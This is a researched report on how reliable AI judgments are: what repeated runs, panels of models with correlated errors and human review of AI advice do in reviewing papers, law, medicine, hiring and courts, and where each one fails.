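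To see whether this was a fluke of individual reviews, the researchers had one reviewer, GPT-5 mini, assess the same papers three times. They measured the effect of rewriting with one review and again with the average of three. Across twelve kinds of rewriting, the two measurements differed by 0.04 points on average and never by more than 0.1, so averaging did not noticeably reduce the bias.

These are averages over many papers, in which most of the random variation had already cancelled out. Averaging three reviews may therefore still make an individual paper's score more stable, but the score would still depend on how boldly the paper was written. The researchers also tried telling the models to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation for its own sake. Ratings fell by 1.36 points on average, but the effects of rewriting did not consistently shrink.

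### Consistent graders and accurate graders

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two models to choose a grader for research papers written by AI agents. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times, using checklists that scientists had helped to write. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade all four times, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

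On the individual checklist items, however, the order was reversed:

| Same result in all four runs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Whether the work passes the integrity check | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Individual items on scientific requirements | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Individual items on integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |

A submission had to satisfy every item to pass, so one changed item could change the verdict. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5's answers varied on the items that decided the outcome, while GPT-6 Astra's varied more on submissions that were failing anyway. GPT-6 Astra never judged a submission both honest and complete, so its repeated verdicts on that question always agreed.

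None of these figures shows which model graded better, and Lee and colleagues warn that a model can grade consistently and still disagree with experts. They therefore compared the automated grades with criticisms from the scientists who had set the tasks. The grades matched all 41 expert judgments on whether a paper had met its stated goal, 83% of those on major weaknesses that the checklists covered, and only 64% of those on scientific quality and impact. In one case, the grading model was highly confident that a paper engaged properly with earlier research, because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The expert objected that these comparisons did not explain why the new method took the form it did.

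Agreement was therefore highest where the scientists had turned their requirements into specific questions beforehand, and lowest where the judgment depended on taste and experience. In hiring, a specific question would be whether an applicant holds the required licence, while judging whether she would run a department well takes taste and experience.

Human reviewers are inconsistent too. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 25.9% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test with four AI models from OpenAI and Google. The models compared papers in pairs, and the researchers used the results to rank the papers and counted the top quarter as accepted. The decisions were often more consistent than those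 of the human committees, especially between models from the same company.

This consistency is a real advantage, since a paper's acceptance should not depend on which committee reads it. The AI rankings also broadly followed the conferences' actual decisions, so they were not arbitrary. But the comparison favours the models, because two human committees consist of different people with different knowledge, while two runs of the same model share the same training. Models from different companies agreed less, and some pairs agreed less than a random baseline. If the models were consistent simply because the papers' quality was obvious, those from different companies should also have agreed with each other.

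### Law, medicine and hiring

On some legal questions, a single model answer can be close to random. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) prepared 500 questions from real court cases, each with the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win. Each model sometimes changed its answer when given exactly the same question, even with the temperature set to zero. Two lawyers who asked the same model the same question could therefore have given a client opposite advice about whether to sue.

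These are older models, and the questions were hard. Stronger models hardly varied on the law-school admission test, but that test has answers its writers consider clearly right, while competent lawyers often disagree about cases that reach court. Even if the vote is not useful here, repetition is, because a lawyer who sees a split verdict learns that the case is close, which a single confident answer would have hidden.

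Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, found the same instability in medicine when they had GPT-4 assess each simulated patient five times. Its ratings followed two standard heart-risk scores well on average, but for patients with the same standard score, it gave a different risk 45 to 48% of the time. When each patient came with 44 details, such as symptoms and medical history, a majority of the five runs agreed on the type of diagnosis only 56% of the time, so a hospital relying on majority voting would have had no majority to follow in the other 44%. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but a hospital could easily repeat the test.

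In the hiring test described earlier, GPT-6.1 Sol rarely changed its verdict on whether a CV fitted the job, but the shortlist could still change from one run to the next. When applicants have nearly equal scores, a change of a point or two can move someone from fifth place to sixth even if the verdict on her CV stays the same. As with the research grades, an organisation needs to measure the consistency of the decision it takes, which for this employer is whom to invite.

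### Where repetition helps most

Repeating a question helps most on problems that take several steps, have one definite answer and allow many different mistakes. In the results below, small models solving school mathematics fit this pattern, except for Qwen3-4B on the harder MATH-500 problems, where voting lowered its accuracy.

| Model and test | Runs | Single answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
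| PaLM-540B, school arithmetic | 40 | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, school arithmetic | 24 | 90.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice high-school mathematics | 24 | 79.6% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice high-school mathematics | 24 | 63.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 24 | 71.4% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5, law-school admission test (77 questions) | 5 | 97.4% | 97.4% |

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain the difference by separating slips in reasoning, which vary from run to run, from gaps in knowledge, which do not. Their paper reviews other people's work and reports no new experiments, and they concede that they cannot tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce. Still, the distinction is a sensible guide. Repeated runs probably help with calculating a filing deadline or a dose from a patient's weight, but probably not with judging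 whether a witness will be believed.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, describes a system in which one model plays a panel of doctors. One role keeps a list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and others watch the cost and check for mistakes. Each role sees what the others have written, so these are not separate runs in the sense used here.

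The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It received a short description of each patient and had to request each further finding, as a doctor would. With OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly and spent less on tests than practising generalist physicians, who averaged 20%. Combining several of these simulated panels raised its accuracy to 85.5%, which is good evidence that repetition can help with a demanding medical task.

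Without any role-playing, o3 got 78.6% of the cases right, and the simulated panel improved that by little more than a percentage point. The panel had a larger effect on the cost of testing, which it cut by about 70%.

The physicians also could not consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines, as they normally could. The journal selects puzzling cases, so the test included no healthy patients and few common illnesses, and it could not show how often the system would raise a false alarm in an ordinary clinic. Most importantly, the physicians diagnosed each patient from scratch and never reviewed the system's conclusions, so the study does not show how many of the system's mistakes a doctor would have caught.

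## Experiments that combine different models

Repeated runs of one model share its biases and gaps in knowledge, so an employer might instead give the same CV to several models from different companies. This helps only if the models tend to be wrong about different applicants.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is the largest comparison. Kim, Garg and colleagues collected models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards that rank language models. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They left out right answers because two good models agree on most questions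 just by being right.

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers make wrong options tempting. Two students who had never met would probably also match more than a third of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a somewhat stricter baseline, which allows for each model's tendency to favour certain option letters when it is wrong. In a small check on 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 and chose the same wrong option on ten of those, or 67%, compared with an expected 31%. The result for Claude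 Sonnet 4.6 was similar. For Claude Opus 4.7, the match was six out of 12, which could be chance.

GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models were all wrong on six of the 46 questions. The exam may contain an error in at least one case, where the answer key gives B and every model chose D.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different developers. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. Having the same developer added only two points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer had the larger effect, adding nearly seven points compared with about five for accuracy.

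Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. It compares how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often they would agree if their errors were independent, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions (81% both right and 1% both wrong). If they agree on 90% instead, the score is the excess agreement, 0.08, divided by the largest possible excess, 0.18, which is 0.44. A score of 0 means no more agreement than independent errors would produce, and 1 is the maximum. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

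The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the rise is not simply due to better models having only the hardest questions left to get wrong. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the rise, since when a key is wrong, accurate models will all give the true answer and be marked wrong.

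Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each developer to grade the rest. These graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from others. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

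### Nine models, about two effective votes

When the only choice is to interview or reject an applicant, the key question is how often the models are wrong about the same person. Kohli measured this for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the votes of nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Given each model's accuracy and the difficulty of the items, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time if the errors were otherwise independent, but it was right 72% of the time.

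Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 items from each of three other datasets. In one, the models chose the more likely of two explanations, and in another, they chose the better of two AI answers.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
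| Better AI answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On three of the four tests, the employer would have done better with one model than with all nine, if it knew which one. Kohli identified the best model by checking the models against the right answers, and an employer would need past cases with known outcomes to do the same.

Labels were more reliable when all nine models agreed, but agreement did not guarantee that they were right. In the main test, the models agreed on 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. On another 22 items, every model was wrong, but they split between the two wrong labels. When at least one model disagreed with the rest, the majority was right only 63% of the time. In a test like this, an employer that sent every split vote to a recruiter would catch most of the majority's errors, but the recruiter would have to read two thirds of the files.

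Several obvious remedies did not help. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. When the models reasoned step by step, that number fell to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Giving more accurate models more weight raised accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Estimating each model's typical mistakes from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%.

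Choosing models from different developers also did little to reduce shared errors. Pairs from the same developer had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Dropping Gemini from the panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

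The sentence pairs came from a collection built to study human disagreement, so a model marked wrong may sometimes have given the same answer as a sizeable minority of people. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

Kohli also reports that simulated panels of people provide about twice as many effective votes as panels of models, between 4.0 and 5.8. To simulate a panel, Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the hundred available, as if the annotators were interchangeable. The most common of those hundred labels also defined the right answer, so the crowd as a whole could never be counted as wrong. This method could not detect errors that recruiters all make because they share a prejudice, so the result is limited evidence for preferring a panel of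 recruiters to a panel of models.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

No rule for choosing among the models' answers can help on a question that all of them get wrong. Chen measured how often this happens in a much larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3%, and a simpler one based on the average correlation predicted 2.1%.

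The prediction is necessarily correct for two models, because it is calculated from pairs, but it became less accurate as Chen enlarged the pool. An employer that relied on pairwise figures would therefore overestimate the benefit of a large panel more than that of a small one. A small panel is still no safer, because all the models in any panel drawn from the 67 would fail on at least those 17 problems.

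| Test | Questions | Every model wrong | Shared failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Graduate-level science, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

The last row comes from an experiment on question format. When the 79 science questions were multiple-choice, each was answered correctly by at least one model. Chen then removed the options and had the models write their own answers. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and ten questions were missed by every model. A panel of five models graded the written answers, so errors shared by the graders may have affected that count.

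When dozens of models answer a question with four options, at least one is likely to guess correctly, which makes shared failure look rarer than it is. Ding's four models, in contrast, were all wrong on 13% of questions from the same science test, even though they were given the options. One lucky model among 50 is also of little use to an employer, because the majority will outvote it. Diagnosing a patient or finding the weakness in a legal claim is closer to free response, since nobody supplies a list that is sure to contain the answer.

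On the first mathematics test, the best single model answered 83.6% of the problems correctly, and at least one model was right on 94.8%. Always choosing a correct answer when there was one would have added 11 points. To see how much of such a gain is achievable, Chen trained several programs on a smaller pool of 15 models to predict which model to trust for each question. Perfect selection from that pool would have added 4.4 points, and the best program achieved about 9% of that gain, which could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini, given a description of every model's strengths, chose the same model every time.

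### When a mixed panel does better

A panel of unequal models can easily do worse than its best member. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models. On average, a group's majority vote was ten points less accurate than its best model on a hard test and two points less accurate on an easier one. The two weaker models often outvoted the best one when it was right.

A fairer test compares models of roughly equal accuracy. Chen took six such models and compared three answers from different models with three answers from the best one. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. Mixing models was 2.7 points more accurate on average, with gains of between one and five points depending on how the questions were divided. On competition mathematics, the gain was two points and could have been due to chance. This is direct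 but modest evidence that an employer with a budget for three outputs should get one from each of three equally good models.

Turkmen and colleagues tested ways to choose five of 12 models to combine on medical exam questions rewritten as true-or-false statements. Together, the five most accurate models, mostly from OpenAI, were wrong 17.0% of the time. A method that added whichever model contributed the most new information typically chose five models from four developers and cut the error rate to 16.3%. A method that put more weight on avoiding overlap brought in weak models and did worse than taking the five most accurate. In one of the runs, the best single model was wrong about 16.9% of the time, so even the panel with the 16.3% error rate improved on it by less than a percentage point.

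These methods need many questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to identify models that fail differently from how they write. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended chat prompts and ran the responses through a file-compression program. If two texts have a similar structure, the program can store both together in little more space than one. Suppose that the two texts take up $a$ and $b$ bytes when compressed separately, with $a$ no larger than $b$, and $t$ bytes when compressed together. The distance between them is then

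$$d = \frac{t - a}{b}$$

Texts of similar length or with similar characters also score as close, whatever their structure. The researchers therefore shuffled the characters in each response, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts could explain. The remaining distance reflects how each model arranges its text.

On ten unrelated tests, models that were further apart on this measure chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often (a correlation of −0.22), after the researchers allowed for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The researchers then scored all 501,942 possible panels of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with ordinary panels of equal accuracy. A panel gave an answer only if at least three members agreed on it.

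| Per 100 questions | Diverse panels | Ordinary panels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The diverse panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. When the rule required four matching answers, they abstained more often but were no more reliable when they did answer. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gains are small partly because models differ little from one another, since those from 20 providers wrote in much the same way.

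### Agreement as a filter

Some of the most impressive results for panels come from discarding cases on which the models disagree. *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024) reports that using three models raised precision from 73.1% to 95.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 78 questions and answers in the style of India's civil service exam, and human experts judged which were sound. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B then answered each question separately, and the system approved an item only if all three agreed on the answer.

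Precision here means the share of approved items that were sound. The system approved 45 items, of which 43 were sound, and held back the other 33, of which 19 were also sound. The panel did not correct any wrong answers, and a person would still have had to check more than two fifths of the material. With so few cases, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The original precision is also uncertain, because the text gives 57 sound items but the breakdown of results adds up to 62, which would make it 79%.

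Requiring agreement is less useful when models tend to approve. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged whether AI outputs were valid, and a majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid ones. Letting a minority of the models veto an output raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid outputs. An employer worried about wrongful rejections could similarly send an application to a recruiter if one or two models vote for an interview, although even the veto rule missed more than two thirds of the invalid outputs.

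Researchers can sometimes prove that two models share an error without knowing the right answer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of models a claim and, separately, its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must both be wrong about the same one. An employer could ask two models whether a CV meets a requirement and then, in a fresh run, whether it fails to meet it.

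The test detects errors only when models contradict themselves. Across three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the contradictions could show only that at least 2% to 11% were false. In many of the other errors, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were as consistent as correct answers would have been.

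Gorbett and colleagues also trained a program to find these hidden errors from the models' internal activity. On material similar to its training data, it scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing, and 31% to 48% of the claims it ranked in the most suspicious tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. On unfamiliar datasets, its score dropped to about 0.65, and for some pairs of models it was worse than guessing. The program did just as well using one model's internal activity as it did using both.

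The same study gives further reason to doubt the value of choosing models from different developers. Pairing models from different families reduced their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal signals, that share rose slightly. The rate at which two models are wrong together depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, so an employer that accepts a weaker model for variety may gain nothing.

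### Newer models and real cases

Several of these panels are already dated. Kohli's included GPT-4o, and Gorbett and colleagues used only open models, with reasoning switched off. The shared failure rate on any given test will probably fall as models improve. But if errors continue to become more alike, other models will expose a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. In Chen's pool of 15 models, the best one was wrong on 7.7% of a set of fairly easy questions, and all 15 were wrong on 3.3%, so none of the other 14 models gave the right answer for more than two fifths of the best model's errors. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues compared stronger and weaker models rather than following the same developers over time, so their results make a trend toward more similar errors plausible but don't prove that it will last.

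Models could fail together more or less often on real cases than on test questions. Researchers often choose difficult questions, whereas many job applications are easy to judge, so shared failures could be rarer in practice. But a test question usually contains everything needed to answer it, and a real case may not. If an applicant's CV omits her most relevant job, or a patient's record omits an allergy, every model on the panel lacks that fact, and even models with quite different training may make the same mistake.

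In Kohli's data, about 200 cases were enough for a stable estimate of the number of effective votes. But an organisation that tests its own panel on past cases needs more to measure how often all the models fail together. If all the models were wrong on ten of 200 cases, the true rate could be from about 2% to 9%. If recruiters or doctors judged the same cases without seeing the models' answers, the organisation could see how many of those ten a person gets right.

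## Experiments on people who review AI advice

Human review can fail in two ways: the reviewer may leave a wrong recommendation in place, or overturn a right one. An experiment on review therefore has to measure two things. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of right recommendations that she overturns. If a model's yes-or-no recommendations are wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and the two rates are $c$ and $w$, the share of wrong decisions after review is

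$$e(1-c)+(1-e)\,w$$

Suppose the employer's model is wrong about 10% of applicants, and a recruiter catches 40% of these errors. That leaves six wrong decisions per 100 applicants. If she also overturns 5% of the right recommendations, she adds 4.5 more. The total is then 10.5, slightly worse than the 10 without review. If she overturns only 2%, the total falls to 7.8.

An employer can rarely work out either rate from its own records, because it seldom learns which recommendations were wrong. Researchers therefore take cases with known answers, make some of the AI's recommendations wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, for example, recorded automation bias whenever a trainee radiologist's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This count includes cases that the trainee would have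 got wrong anyway, so the most informative experiments also have people judge the same cases without AI.

### Radiologists shown wrong readings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which was correct for all of the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of images when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

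The suggestions did not come from a real AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the advice.

A newer experiment at the University of Nottingham tested readers with a commercial AI product and mistakes it had actually made. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the ten participants read mammograms for Britain's NHS screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a 2026 AuntMinnie news report on the results, gives figures for 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had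 missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers alone (about ten) but only 39% with the AI (five or six).

False alarms did less harm. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy breast, readers correctly gave the all-clear in 39% of cases, up from 21% when they read alone. The unaided round always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers the AI had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This small difference probably doesn't explain the whole drop in detection.

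Less experienced readers of medical scans may find AI false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 23% of the time, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without the AI.

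### Physicians advised by a language model

Physicians can usually choose whether to consult a chatbot, and training might help them question its answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that included both safeguards. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary reference sources, or both. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

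Physicians who received the faulty recommendations put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These averages include three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians given faulty advice got about 62% of the other three cases right, nearly 29 percentage points below the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap may have been larger among those who read a faulty recommendation. But every participant had access to AI, so the trial didn't measure how many of these cases they would have solved alone.

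Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, measured responses to right and wrong advice without planting errors in it. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a scan and a short description of the patient. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives ranges because the researchers counted cases with sound and faulty explanations separately.

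| Form of advice | Model's first diagnosis right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses and only 6 to 9% of the right ones, although a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may still not find the right one. This group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the radiologists working alone. The gains in the other two groups could have been due to chance.

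Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned this way. In cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no statistically significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who could see its answers.

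Doctors may defer less to AI in routine work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, compared notes written by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than guessing. This suggests that the doctors weren't just copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show how often they caught its errors.

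### Recruiters and biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States, most of them not professional recruiters, to choose three of five applicants for interview. Two of the applicants were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants did this four times, with four minutes in each round to read the CVs and, in three of the rounds, a simulated AI's recommendations.

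Participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the AI recommended only white or only non-white applicants for high-status jobs, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. Even participants who described the recommendations as poor quality shifted towards them.

The four applicants were equally qualified, so no individual CV showed that a recommendation was wrong. Participants could follow every recommendation and still choose qualified people. The bias was visible only across many choices, and a recruiter who reviews one vacancy at a time may never see that pattern. An employer would probably detect such a bias more reliably by comparing selection rates across groups than by asking recruiters to examine each application more closely.

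Professionals in a European experiment deferred to AI much less, but its bias still affected their choices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, with money at stake. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

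Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. Participants therefore ignored much of the AI's advice but still adopted some of its bias.

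Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Differences between the two experiments could explain the contrast. The American participants had no obvious way to choose among the qualified applicants except by the AI's recommendations. The Europeans had stated their own preferences beforehand and overrode the AI partly to follow those preferences.

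### Judges and risk scores

Courts are harder to study in this way because when a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have offended if released. Researchers therefore mostly compare what judges do with and without an algorithm's advice.

Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, reports that judges who received its recommendations in one experiment followed them 70% of the time. However, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Judges may already have agreed with most of the recommendations. Similarly, an employer whose recruiters approve 95% of a model's recommendations can't tell from that figure whether the recruiters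 are deferring to the model or would have made the same decisions alone.

Judges do not always improve on the advice when they depart from it. In Virginia, according to the same paper, judges gave young defendants lighter sentences than their high risk scores implied and used the scores less over time. The scheme did not bring the expected gains in public safety. Leniency towards the young may be defensible as fair even if it raises reoffending. But *Man and machine* also reports that race predicted judges' departures from the advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests that some overrides reflected prejudice.

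These experiments all concern numerical scores. A language model's opinion on a legal case gives a lawyer arguments as well as a conclusion, and she may find the arguments harder to set aside than a score, or easier to check.

### People with AI compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). A positive number means the combination did better.

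| Combination compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The person, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI advice usually helped people, but when the AI was more accurate than people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. The paper illustrates this with two tasks from one study. An AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people scored 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers scored 69%. On classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

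An employer whose model is more accurate than its recruiters should therefore expect to lose some accuracy if the recruiters make the final decision after seeing the model's recommendations. But these are averages over very different tasks, and the studies date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most research on language models. The researchers also scored performance only on what they chose to measure, so the results don't reflect other reasons for review, such as having someone who is answerable to the applicant.

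Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and reached a less pessimistic conclusion. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people who saw an AI's explanations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.31). With both feedback and explanations, the estimated effect was positive (*g* = 0.30), though the data were also compatible with no benefit. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result.

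If feedback does matter, reviewers will get little of it from irreversible decisions, because people often discover the errors late or never. Training reviewers on old cases with known outcomes could supply some of the missing feedback.

### Why seeing the answer destroys independence

A reviewer's errors can overlap with a model's even if she never sees its advice, because some cases are hard for both. If she does see it, the model's mistakes can also cause some of hers. Of the cancers the AI missed in the Nottingham experiment, the median reader missed about twice as many when reading with the AI as when reading alone.

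A reviewer's approval is also weaker evidence if she tends to approve errors. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer approves 90% of its correct recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones. She approves 810 correct recommendations and 70 wrong ones, so 8% of the approved recommendations are wrong, compared with 10% before her review. If she approved only 30% of the wrong ones, 3.6% of the approved recommendations would be wrong, but no one could tell the difference from her approval alone.

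A reviewer may also become more confident without learning anything about the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

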